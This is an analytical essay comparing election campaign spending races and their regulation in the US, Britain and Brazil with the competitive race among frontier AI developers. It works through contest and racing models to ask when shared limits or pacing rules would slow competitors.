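# What campaign spending races show about restraining competition in AI

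## Two races and what restraint would mean

A race is a contest in which each competitor does more because its rivals do, though all of them might prefer that everyone did less. In election campaigns, candidates for the same seat raise and spend money against one another. Democracies have tried for more than a century to restrain them with spending limits, voluntary pledges, public money, disclosure rules and fines, and many of these attempts have failed. The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are now in a race too, and some of the people who run them want to slow it down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing for slower development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Laws that would slow all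 of these companies together are still mostly proposals.

### Why candidates keep spending

To be heard, a candidate needs some money for staff, travel, leaflets, and enough advertising that voters recognise the name. Past that point, an extra advertisement tells voters little new, and a candidate with no opponent would stop buying. When there is an opponent, the effect of one campaign depends on how much the other is doing, because voters choose between candidates. An advertisement can then be worth its price just because it cancels one from the other side.

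The prize makes this worse, because a candidate who loses with 49 percent of the vote gets no seat and can't recover the money spent. Economists call this a winner-take-all contest, where the leader gets all or most of the prize and the others get little for what they spent. The fixed election date adds to the problem. Unspent money is of little use to the loser after that day, and a candidate who falls behind in the last week has no later round to catch up in.

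In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of such contests, in which a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Suppose that a seat is worth $20 million to each of two candidates and their backers. If both spend $1 million, each has an even chance. If one raises its spending to $3.5 million while the other stays put, its chance of winning rises to 78 percent, which is well worth the extra money. The opponent has the same incentive to spend more. Whenever both spend the same amount below $5 million, either can gain more than a dollar of expected prize by spending another dollar. The escalation stops when each spends $5 million, a quarter of the prize. Together they have then spent $8 million more than at the start, and each still has an even chance.

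The basic case for a limit is that a ceiling of $1 million on both candidates would leave the odds unchanged and save the $8 million. Capping only one of them would give the other a large advantage, so a candidate can sincerely favour a limit and still keep raising money until it applies to both.

Real votes do not follow money so neatly. In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress although Republicans had spent more on advertising (EconoTimes, *Democrats Take Both Chambers as Republicans Outspend Them on Ads*, 2026). But a national total is weak evidence about what an extra dollar does in one close district, and candidates in close districts plainly act as if it makes a difference. The advertising-tracking firm AdImpact put spending on political advertising in the 2025-26 cycle at $12.06 billion across federal and state contests, 8 percent more than in the 2024 presidential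 cycle and about three times as much as in the 2018 midterm cycle (Greenwood, *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, 2026). The Texas Senate race alone accounted for $600 million of the 2025-26 total.

### Who spends, and what a law can limit

The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, the main campaign finance law for US federal elections, limits contributions, bans some sources of money and requires campaigns to file public reports. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has administered and enforced it since 1975. The president nominates its six commissioners and the Senate confirms them.

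Candidates, parties and outside groups all spend money to influence voters. Contribution limits cap what one donor may give to a candidate or party. In the 2025-26 cycle an individual could give a national party $44,300 a year for its ordinary account, according to the FEC's *Statistical Summary of 12-Month Campaign Activity of the 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2026). Political action committees (PACs) pool money from members, employees or supporters, and a typical PAC may give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election.

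A super PAC, by contrast, may take unlimited sums from individuals, corporations and unions, but may not give anything to a candidate. It makes independent expenditures, which means it spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any candidate. Super PACs grew out of two court rulings in 2010. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on corporate and union spending on election messages, and a lower court then struck down limits on donations to groups that do not coordinate with candidates (Dominican Republic Post, *How US midterms have cost a record $12bn*, 2026). The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned super PAC, had spent $489 million by early November 2026.

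A spending limit caps what a candidate, party or group may spend on a campaign, so it restrains the race directly. A contribution limit caps what each donor may give, which makes money harder to raise, but a candidate with enough donors can still spend any amount. Since 1976, the US Supreme Court has allowed limits on contributions while striking down compulsory limits on spending. Britain, by contrast, has capped candidates' spending since 1883, and for most of that time it did not limit what a donor could give.

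The American choice has had visible results. In 2025 the 1,648 PACs with a corporate sponsor, which are subject to contribution limits, raised $205 million, while 2,052 super PACs raised $1.1 billion. By late October 2026 the candidates in 474 House and Senate races had raised $3.33 billion, and outside groups had reported spending $3.69 billion on the same races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), a tally from FEC filings. About 68 percent of the outside money went to opposing a candidate rather than supporting one. One would expect this in a contest over relative standing, where lowering an opponent's standing helps as much as raising one's own.

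Three more terms come up often. Soft money meant donations to US parties outside the federal contribution limits; Congress banned national parties from taking it in 2002. Coordinated spending is money a party spends in cooperation with its own candidate. Greenwood notes that the Supreme Court removed the ceiling on this spending in the summer of 2026. Public financing is government money for campaigns, usually given on the condition that the candidate accept a spending limit.

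### The race in AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. In December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, is trying to catch up, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind.

AI companies compete for customers and for capital, and investors fund the next model based on sales of the last one. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). That is more than six times what all American campaigns, parties and groups together spent on advertising in two years. The companies also bid for the few researchers who know how to run the largest training projects.

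The last prize has no counterpart in an election. Developers now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. If a better model speeds up the work on its successor, a small lead could grow, and the company in front might become impossible to catch. Nobody knows how far this will go, but the more a developer expects leads to grow this way, the more it will see the contest as winner-take-all.

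AI companies argue that if one of them paused, it would change who leads but barely change the risk. Amodei's September essay, which Karpf quotes, blames a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for making the dangers worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei considers the problem in a world where a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI. Other companies cite foreign competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party means to overtake the United States by 2030, and a Google submission telling the same government that its policy decisions would decide the outcome of a global competition.

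UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's school of public policy, describes a 2026 model that formalizes this argument. In the model, firms may keep racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) even after the expected value of reaching it has turned negative. Wioletta Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

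In an invented example, five firms race for a prize worth 100. Each spends 5 and has a one-in-five chance of winning, so the race is worth 15 to each firm before counting the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would cost every firm 200, and its probability is 20 percent if all five race and 18 percent if one drops out. Staying in is therefore worth 15 − 40 = −25, and dropping out is worth −36. Every firm stays in, although all five would be better off at zero if nobody raced. Quitting alone makes sense only if it brings the probability below 12.5 percent, and a firm that thinks its rivals would quickly fill the gap won't expect so large a drop.

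One reason to be wary of this argument from the companies is that it excuses whatever they were going to do anyway. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and a shared speed limit favors whoever is ahead. Abiri disputes the premise that speed produces a lasting lead, arguing that a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains very little because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But a gap that narrow also supports the companies' fear, because a pause of a few months could be enough to lose first place. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly in even a selfish competitor's interest. If that doubt is correct, AI companies are in a different kind of race from political candidates.

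Anthropic's own practice offers a small piece of evidence about how much restraint a company thinks it can exercise alone. Amodei's November essay proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI: a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model starts helping with its successor. Anthropic already applies a version of this rule internally, with a 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Anthropic may have had technical reasons for the shorter period, but the difference is about what one would expect from a company that favours a limit when its rivals are not yet bound by one.

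### What developers could hold back

Pacing is the usual word for deliberately slowing the training, release or internal use of more capable models. A developer can make the next training run smaller or start it later. Once a model is trained, the developer can test it for longer before anyone relies on it and let outsiders do some of the testing. It can also restrict how its own staff use the model, above all whether they use it to work on its successor, and hold back the public release.

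These measures differ in what they slow and in how easily outsiders can check them. Rivals can easily see a delayed release, and the delay costs the developer sales, but it does not slow a company that keeps using the unreleased model for its own research. Limits on internal use more directly address worries about recursive self-improvement, but outsiders can hardly check them. A rule that covers only one of these activities therefore encourages displacement, in which restricted activity moves to a form, place or actor that the rule does not cover. American campaign money shifted in much this way from parties to super PACs.

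*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of research questions, lists further options for governments: inspections and audits, central allocation of computing power, a cap on the number of firms, and arrangements under which companies share windfall profits. Profit-sharing reduces the value of winning instead of restricting effort directly. In Tullock's model each competitor spends a quarter of what winning is worth, so halving the prize halves the spending. Election law can seldom reduce the prize this way, because two candidates cannot split a seat. AI developers could split profits, so their race may be easier to calm in this respect. This comparison is inferred from the model, and nobody has tested it.

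### Why look at elections

People who write about restraining AI usually compare it to nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that many of the proposed remedies have antecedents in proposals for nuclear arms control. The comparison fits rivalry between governments better than it fits a contest among private companies that share a legislature, hire lawyers to read its statutes closely and can challenge them in court. Candidates and parties do all of this, and they also help choose the people who write the rules. In 2026, donors with ties to the AI industry were among the largest sources of election money, according to KLCC's *This year's midterms are the most expensive in U.S. history* (2026).

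The campaign record is also long, and regulators publish much of it. Dozens of countries have tried different kinds of limits, and some have repealed them and tried again. According to the FEC, US congressional candidates spent $320.7 million in 2013 and $851.9 million in 2025, both pre-election years. Contribution limits were in force throughout, and inflation explains only a small part of the rise. No comparable record exists for spending on frontier training runs.

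*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls for historical case studies of how governments have reduced race dynamics, and campaign finance is a good candidate. Few people have compared it with AI development at length, so most lessons drawn from one for the other are inferences, and their strength depends on how similar the two contests are. One obvious difference is that AI development has no election day.

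Designing or judging a restraint on AI developers involves nine tasks, and campaign reformers have had to do all of them.

1. Test whether the contest is a race that a limit would slow. Competitors who spend for reasons of their own will not calm down because their rivals do.
2. Choose what to limit, and at what level.
3. Get rivals to promise restraint. Such a pledge, which no law requires, may come from one competitor or from several together.
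4. Reward those who accept a limit, as public financing does.
5. Require disclosure, so that rivals and regulators can see who is keeping to it.
6. Close the ways around the limit.
7. Enforce it before the contest ends. A fine that arrives after the vote leaves the winner in the seat.
8. Defend it in court.
9. Keep it in force when the competitors it binds spend money to get rid of it.

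## Testing whether it is a race that a limit would slow

A limit can sometimes raise spending, even between competitors who spend because their rivals do. Economists have worked out when a limit helps and when it backfires in campaigns and lobbying, using models simple enough to check by hand. Several recent models of AI racing use much the same mathematics, so the simple case is a useful place to start.

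### What a limit does to two candidates

Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017), in *Money and Politics*, built their model to explain a Brazilian reform that capped spending in elections for mayor. Candidate i spends an amount xᵢ and has a quality aᵢ, which covers everything that attracts votes apart from money, such as already holding the office. The chance of winning is the candidate's share of all spending, weighted by quality:

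pᵢ = aᵢxᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ

Winning is worth 1, and each unit of spending costs the candidate cᵢ, which is high for candidates who struggle to raise money. The payoff is therefore pᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. If every a and c equals 1, this is Tullock's contest again, with the seat worth 1 instead of $20 million.

Call the quality-weighted total Y. A candidate who is free to choose how much to spend keeps spending until the next unit costs as much as it adds to the chance of winning, which makes that chance 1 − cᵢY/aᵢ. The two candidates' chances add up to one, so Y = 1/(c₁/a₁ + c₂/a₂).

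When the rivals are equal (every a and c equals 1), the result matches Tullock's. Each spends 0.25 and has a payoff of 0.25. Limiting each rival's spending to 0.1 keeps the chances even and raises each payoff to 0.4.

Suppose the rival pays three times as much for money as the favourite, so c is 1 for the favourite and 3 for the rival. Without a limit, the favourite spends 0.1875 and wins 75 percent of the time, and the rival spends 0.0625. Under a limit of 0.1, the favourite spends 0.1, but the rival raises its spending to about 0.083, because extra spending improves its chance more when the favourite spends less. Total spending falls from 0.25 to about 0.18, and the favourite's chance of winning falls to about 55 percent.

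| Case | Spending | Chance of winning | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, no limit | 0.25 and 0.25 | 50% and 50% | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Equal rivals, limit of 0.1 on both | 0.1 and 0.1 | 50% and 50% | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Equal rivals, limit of 0.1 on the first only | 0.1 and 0.216 | 32% and 68% | 0.216 and 0.468 |
| Unequal rivals, no limit | 0.1875 and 0.0625 | 75% and 25% | 0.563 and 0.063 |
| Unequal rivals, limit of 0.1 on both | 0.1 and 0.083 | 55% and 45% | 0.448 and 0.205 |

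Equal rivals would both vote for the limit. In the unequal contest, the favourite would vote against it because its payoff drops by a fifth, while the rival's more than triples. The limit also saves less than it appears to, because the rival's money is expensive to raise. Including the cost of raising money, the two contestants' combined cost is 0.348 under the limit, compared with 0.375 before.

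A limit can also bring in new competitors. In this model, a candidate runs only if a/c is larger than Y. A third candidate who pays 5 for each unit of money has a ratio of 0.2 and stays out when Y is 0.25. The limit lowers Y to about 0.18, so this candidate enters and wins roughly 5 percent of the time. Brazilian towns with tighter limits had more candidates. Avis and colleagues also prove that a tighter limit never raises total spending when all candidates have the same quality, but can raise it when their qualities differ.

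A ceiling on campaign spending brings the favourite back towards the others, which seems to clash with Karpf's complaint that a shared speed limit on AI favours whoever is ahead. The difference is that money spent on one campaign is gone by the next, while AI capability accumulates, so a limit on how fast everyone may add to it leaves the existing gap in place. A limit on AI would level the race only if it bound the leader first, for instance by applying only above a set level of capability. This reasoning suggests, as a rough check on any proposal, that a limit the leading company supports probably preserves its lead.

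### When a limit raises the total

In this model, spending more improves the odds of winning but never guarantees it. Che and Gale studied the opposite extreme in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), where two lobbyists compete for one favour from a politician, such as a contract or a licence. The one who spends more always wins, and the loser does not get the money back.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 to one lobbyist and 4 to the other. The weaker lobbyist will never spend more than 4, so the favourite could always win by spending slightly more than that. Neither can settle on a fixed amount below 4, because the other could win by spending slightly more, so both choose how much to spend at random. The weaker lobbyist spends nothing 60 percent of the time. On average the favourite spends 2 and the weaker lobbyist 0.8, for a total of 2.8, and the favourite wins 80 percent of the time.

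If neither lobbyist may spend more than 1.9, the favourite can no longer outspend a rival who goes to the limit. Spending 1.9 gives the weaker lobbyist at least an even chance at a prize it values at 4. That chance is worth at least 2, so both lobbyists always spend 1.9. Expected total spending rises from 2.8 to 3.8, and the favourite's chance of winning falls to 50 percent. A limit between 2 and 4 leaves the expected total at 2.8, and only a limit below 1.4 reduces it. Che and Gale add that limits on each competitor's research and development could likewise raise total spending and shorten the expected time to an innovation.

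Kaplan and Wettstein, in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, objected that real spending limits can be broken or avoided. Ehud Barak's party broke the limit in the 1999 Israeli election, won, and paid a fine of $3.2 million. The University of Oregon followed the strict rules on recruiting college athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. If a limit only makes extra spending more expensive, and equally so for both lobbyists, the one willing to bear the higher cost still wins. Visible spending falls, but the total cost, which now includes fines, risk and effort, stays at 2.8 in the example, and the favourite still wins 80 percent of the time.

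Che and Gale (2006), in their reply, accepted this for lobbyists who face the same costs. When one lobbyist raises money more easily, a plain fine on spending above the limit still changes nothing. A penalty such as prison hurts both lobbyists equally, which reduces the favourite's advantage, so the contest becomes closer and the total cost rises. The same happens when a limit on money pushes lobbyists towards other kinds of effort and the favourite had relied more on money. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Caps on Political Contributions, Monetary Penalties and Politician Preferences*, found that even plain fines alter the outcome if the politician already prefers one side.

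All of this requires a contest with a few unequal rivals. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, showed that with many contestants a limit always lowers total spending, so long as each further unit of effort costs no more than the last. Each contestant in a crowd faces almost the same competition as the others, so a small change in the limit can't suddenly bring a discouraged rival back in. AI development has three leading companies and a handful of pursuers, so it is much closer to a contest with few rivals.

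Nobody has tested whether AI developers would behave like Che and Gale's lobbyists, but they plausibly could. A ceiling on the size of training runs would most constrain the company that relies most on computing power. A smaller rival with good researchers might then decide it could catch the leader and work harder on better methods. The risk of intensifying the race is greatest with a loose ceiling. In the lobbying example, the harmful limits lie between 1.4 and 2, just below the point where a limit starts to matter, and a legislature looking for a compromise could easily choose one in that range.

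### Models of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, assumes that only the first team to finish matters. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

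If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety when that figure exceeds 1, where μ is the maximum capability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two. With enmity at 1, letting two teams see each other's capabilities raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent, because close rivals learn that they are close and choose less safety.

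In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. No team can slow down and see whether others follow, so a regulator can't use the model to predict whether restraint would spread.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to the campaign model. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The contest runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. In the main example, a year's head start multiplies the odds of beating a rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of both rivals wins 55 percent of the time. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three developers.

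In this model, each developer decides whether to delay another month based on how much danger the delay would remove. Three developers acting together would accept the month if it cut the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A developer acting alone would require a cut of about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 make up for the delay itself, 0.5 arise because the developer bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and 7.5 come from its fear of losing the prize.

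When the three race, they put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits them best, they put 0.06 percent of their computing power into that research, finish in 69 months and face a 6 percent chance. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, the chance is still 47 percent.

These figures come from assumptions, and much of the answer depends on one of them, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan takes that chance and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers choose a research share of 50 percent. The model therefore can't show that rivalry drives developers, only how strong rivalry would have to be to explain that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed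 is 25 percent instead, the fear of losing the prize explains less than half of the extra risk on average, and each developer's bearing only part of the danger explains more. A common rule would still cut the risk in that case, from 25 to about 4 percent.

A safety requirement that does not limit speed does worse. If all three developers had to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent.

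In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study how far two firms develop a technology before they stop for good. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and as its market share grows. With one set of values from the paper, firms whose market shares don't depend on technology stop at a level of 1.0. If shares do depend on technology, competition can push the leader to at most 3.5, provided that each firm sees at once when the other stops. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. A limit in this setting mainly has to make stopping visible, because past a certain level of danger each firm already wants to stop if the other does.

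### Where the two contests differ

An extra campaign advertisement mostly cancels an opponent's, so voters lose little under a limit, but an extra month of AI research produces a better model that people want to use. Gan leaves customers' gains out of the developers' goals, which helps explain why the best common pace comes out so slow. Anyone setting a real limit would have to count the delay to medical research and cheaper services.

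A campaign spending limit saves candidates money as soon as it binds, even if they do nothing with the time and money it frees. Slowing AI development reduces risk only if something useful happens in the extra time, and this is probably the largest difference between the two cases. In Gan's model, safety research continues while capability research slows, and each year of safety research removes nearly two thirds of the danger at every later stage. Without that research, a slower pace makes catastrophe more likely, because the world spends longer exposed to dangerous models and is no better prepared for the next ones.

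An election law covers everyone on the ballot, but a national AI law covers only the companies in one country, so the third row of the table is the relevant one. There, restraint by one competitor slows the other, but not by much. When only one of two equal rivals is limited, the limited one wins 32 percent of the time instead of 50, and the other cuts its spending from 0.25 to 0.216 because a weaker opponent takes less spending to beat. Gan finds the same pattern among AI companies. If one developer adopts the slow pace alone, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

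How much a country would lose by slowing down alone depends on what the loser of the race gets. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries. If the race ends safely, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is close to 1, as it always is for candidates competing for a single seat, the loser gets almost nothing and each side has a strong reason to race. If W is small, the loser still gets most of the benefits, and a moratorium could be in both countries' self-interest.

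W falls when knowledge leaks to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson (2026) use cases like these in *The AI Race Isn't Real* to argue that a leader who speeds up often pulls competitors along. If so, a limit on the leader may also slow the followers who copy it, and a national limit would have a smaller downside than the table suggests. Campaign spending doesn't help opponents in this way, because a candidate can't win with an opponent's advertisements.

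Gan considers the extreme case in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would move the whole industry, including itself, closer to danger. Developers would then slow to the common pace without any rule requiring it. In practice, companies fall well short of this, because they publish late and keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

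In a campaign, mostly the candidates and their donors pay for the escalation, but an AI catastrophe would also harm people who have no stake in any developer. Gan's common rule maximises what the developers themselves expect to earn and ignores everyone else's losses. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that firms would lose only their profits in a disaster, and note that firms which also cared about losses to society would find it easier to hold back. A limit that all developers would accept could therefore still be too loose for everyone else.

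This changes the reason for a limit as well as its level. Campaign limits work partly as a truce, which each side accepts because it binds the other. When the harm falls on outsiders, a limit on AI looks more like a limit on pollution. It could be justified even if no developer wanted it and none was responding to a rival, but its designers could expect much less help from the companies in making it work.

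### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson deny that AI development is a race, at least between the United States and China. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but they argue that AI has no such endpoint, only a continuing competition in which a lead brings small and temporary rewards. Rivals copy advances within months. Being first doesn't secure a market, because customers switch easily between models and care about price and speed as well as intelligence. The only lasting way to win a military race would be to use a temporary lead to disable the other country permanently, which they call a catastrophe.

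A finish line would make racing more attractive, but firms can race without one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms with no prize and no end date. Each firm earns continuous profits that rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a rate β. The leader risks disaster only when it is beyond a safety threshold, which moves forward at a speed g as safety research advances. The risk can grow with the distance past the threshold.

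The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh measure with a single number, the effective hazard. When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and the firms cannot keep to the safe pace together. When it is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and racing forever is not. Between these two values, both are equilibria.

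In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two level firms that pace together at the threshold each get 0.4 for every unit of current profit, while two that race each get 0.345. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm with a small lead gets slightly less by slowing down than by racing, so it races. A limit could do the most good here, because it only has to move both firms from one stable pattern to another that both prefer.

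The lack of an end date may even make restraint easier. A candidate who breaks a truce in the last week of a campaign faces no consequences before the vote, but AI developers will still be competing next quarter. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of future racing can keep two firms at the safe pace. The threat weakens if a company can hide its newest models from its rival, since it can then build a larger lead before the rival responds.

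A second answer to Arbel and Tokson is that recursive self-improvement could give one developer a durable lead. They treat this as the one serious case for such a lead but doubt it, because returns to research usually diminish, scaling laws (measured relations between the resources spent on a model and its performance) also show diminishing returns, and limited supplies of chips and electricity will slow everyone. The scaling laws are the weakest of these reasons, because they describe the effect of more resources when the method stays the same, whereas the worry is about models that improve the method. The limits on chips and electricity are a better reason for doubt.

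Whether the prize is real matters less to a designer of limits, though, than whether developers act as if it were. Arbel and Tokson concede that talk of a race can create one, because each country reads the other's investment as a threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people overestimate what they would gain by winning. If both are right, there is more to gain from restraint, because some of the pressure to race comes from a mistake. But companies and governments that make this mistake will keep racing until someone persuades them otherwise or stops them.

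The direct test is whether competitors would do less if their rivals did less. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 about backing a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said "I would prefer that". Neither answer committed a company to pausing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. They often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk to themselves was 0.9, and raising that maximum from 0.6 to 0.9 made no significant difference. Volunteers are a poor stand-in for companies with boards and investors, but the result gives little reason to think that danger alone will slow a competitor down.

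Better evidence comes from how developers respond to rivals, and Arbel and Tokson give some examples even though they argue that there is no race. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, competitors shifted their research towards them. After DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, Meta reportedly set up teams to analyze its techniques. These companies did more because a rival had, even though there was no clear endpoint to reach first.

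## Choosing what to limit and at what level

If AI developers do more because their rivals do, a limit could slow them all, but lawmakers would first have to decide what to limit and at what level. Britain, Brazil and Canada have made both decisions for election campaigns, and economists have measured some of the results.

### Britain since 1883

The British general election of 1880 was notoriously corrupt and expensive. The two main parties responded by passing the Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act of 1883. It made several forms of bribery a crime, banned payments to canvassers and, from the 1885 election on, capped what each candidate could spend.

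The cap grew with the number of registered voters (Fouirnaies 2020, *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?*, appendix). In a borough, usually a town, a candidate could spend £380 plus £30 for each complete thousand voters above the first 2,000. In a county, usually a rural seat, the figures were £710 and £60. With 10,000 voters, the cap was £620 in a borough and £1,190 in a county. Parliament allowed more in counties because their voters were harder to reach. *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, an earlier version first circulated in 2016, quotes MPs who wanted lower county limits because transport had improved. Parliament had changed the amounts thirteen times by 2015.

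Candidates had been reporting their expenses since 1854, so historians can compare campaigns before and after the cap. *It Takes Money to Make MPs* (Cagé and Dewitte, 2025) compiles the returns from 40 general elections between 1857 and 2017. The average candidate spent €141,120 in 1857–85 and €4,999 in 2001–17, both in 2017 euros. A campaign once cost 27 years of average household earnings and now costs about two months' worth.

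The limits explain only part of this fall. The average candidate spent 73 percent of the permitted amount in the elections from 1885 to 1911, but 33 percent in those from 2001 to 2017. Small parties with little money now run more candidates, which lowers the average, but the top two candidates in each constituency also moved further below the limit. Most British candidates today would spend the same if the limit were somewhat higher.

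Cagé and Dewitte offer two reasons. Many candidates can't raise enough money to reach the limit, because local parties have had to find most of their own funds. Campaign methods have also changed. Victorian candidates sometimes hired hundreds of canvassers and messengers, including voters they paid for almost no work. The secret ballot and a much larger electorate made this less useful, so candidates turned to leaflets, posters and newspaper advertisements. Radio and television then shifted attention to the national parties, whose spending had no limit until 2000. The internet later gave candidates cheap ways to find and reach particular voters.

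Although candidates came to spend less, the link between a candidate's share of local spending and share of the vote grew stronger from the 1880s until the end of the twentieth century. Cagé and Dewitte calculate that, over the whole period, an extra percentage point of the spending in a constituency (€905 on average) went with about 1.1 percent more votes (119 on average). Part of the link probably exists because popular candidates find it easier to raise money. But candidates who believe that spending wins votes still have a reason to outspend each other, so the limit has to keep restraining them.

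### What happens when a limit gets looser

So much else changed in Britain after 1883 that the long decline can't show what effect the limits had. Fouirnaies therefore compared constituencies where reforms changed the limits by different amounts. The largest reform, in 1918, cut the average limit by about £107,000 in counties and £25,000 in boroughs, after adjusting for inflation. If limits affect campaigns, county campaigns should have changed more than borough campaigns.

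The study covers more than 70,000 candidates between 1885 and 2019. Looser limits made campaigns more expensive, mostly through advertising, while fewer people ran and incumbents did better. In one set of estimates, excluding returns with unresolved errors, each extra £10,000 of permitted spending raised average spending by about £5,300 and the incumbent's vote share by about 0.7 percentage points. It also reduced the number of candidates by about one for every twenty constituencies. Conservative candidates spent about £5,800 of the extra £10,000 and Labour candidates only about £1,800, so a looser limit mainly helped the party with richer supporters.

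These results depend heavily on the 1918 reform. Without the elections before it, the estimated rise in spending falls from about £5,300 to £1,060, and the effect on incumbents is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect on the number of candidates holds up better. When Fouirnaies uses only the elections after 1948, the estimated effect on incumbents ranges from a loss of four points to a gain of eleven, depending on what else the calculation accounts for. Parliament also gave many women the vote in 1918, and comparing counties with boroughs removes the effect of that change only if it affected both equally.

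### Brazil's rule of 2015

Brazil provides a cleaner test. After a corruption scandal in which construction companies paid for political campaigns, the Supreme Court banned corporate donations, and in September 2015 Congress capped spending. Candidates for mayor could spend up to R$100,000 (about $30,000) or 70 percent of the most that any candidate in the same town had spent in the previous election, whichever was higher.

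The two parts of the rule meet at previous top spending of R$142,857, because 70 percent of that is R$100,000. There would have been no jump in the limit at that point without the law's adjustment for inflation. The flat R$100,000 rose by 8 percent, for inflation since October 2015, while the 70 percent limits rose by 33.7 percent, for inflation since the 2012 election. A town whose top spender in 2012 had spent slightly less than R$142,857 therefore had a limit of R$108,039 in 2016. A town just above that point had a limit of about R$133,700, roughly a quarter higher.

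Nobody in 2012 could have known about the rule, so no candidate had chosen a spending level to end up on one side of the line. The towns just above and just below it should therefore be alike in most respects apart from the limit, and Avis and colleagues compared them. Their December 2017 draft gives these figures:

- The top spender in a town spent R$84,823 on average under the lower limit and R$95,036 under the higher one.
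- The lower limit added 0.26 candidates to an average of 2.9, an increase of 9 percent.
- Candidates under the higher limit were on average 40 percent wealthier.
- Mayors who could run again were 11 percentage points less likely to win re-election under the lower limit. Their average rate was only 23 percent, which includes mayors who chose not to run.

The higher limit mostly helped candidates who could afford to spend more. Incumbents spent R$10,312 more under it, while their challengers together spent only R$1,108 more, an increase that could be due to chance. Total spending in a town rose by about 4 percent, which could also be due to chance. This is consistent with the contest model, in which a limit can change who wins without reducing total spending much.

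The version that Avis and colleagues published in 2022 confirms the direction of these findings. Stricter limits lowered re-election rates and attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy and relied less on their own money. The paper also found that education and health did not improve significantly in the short run.

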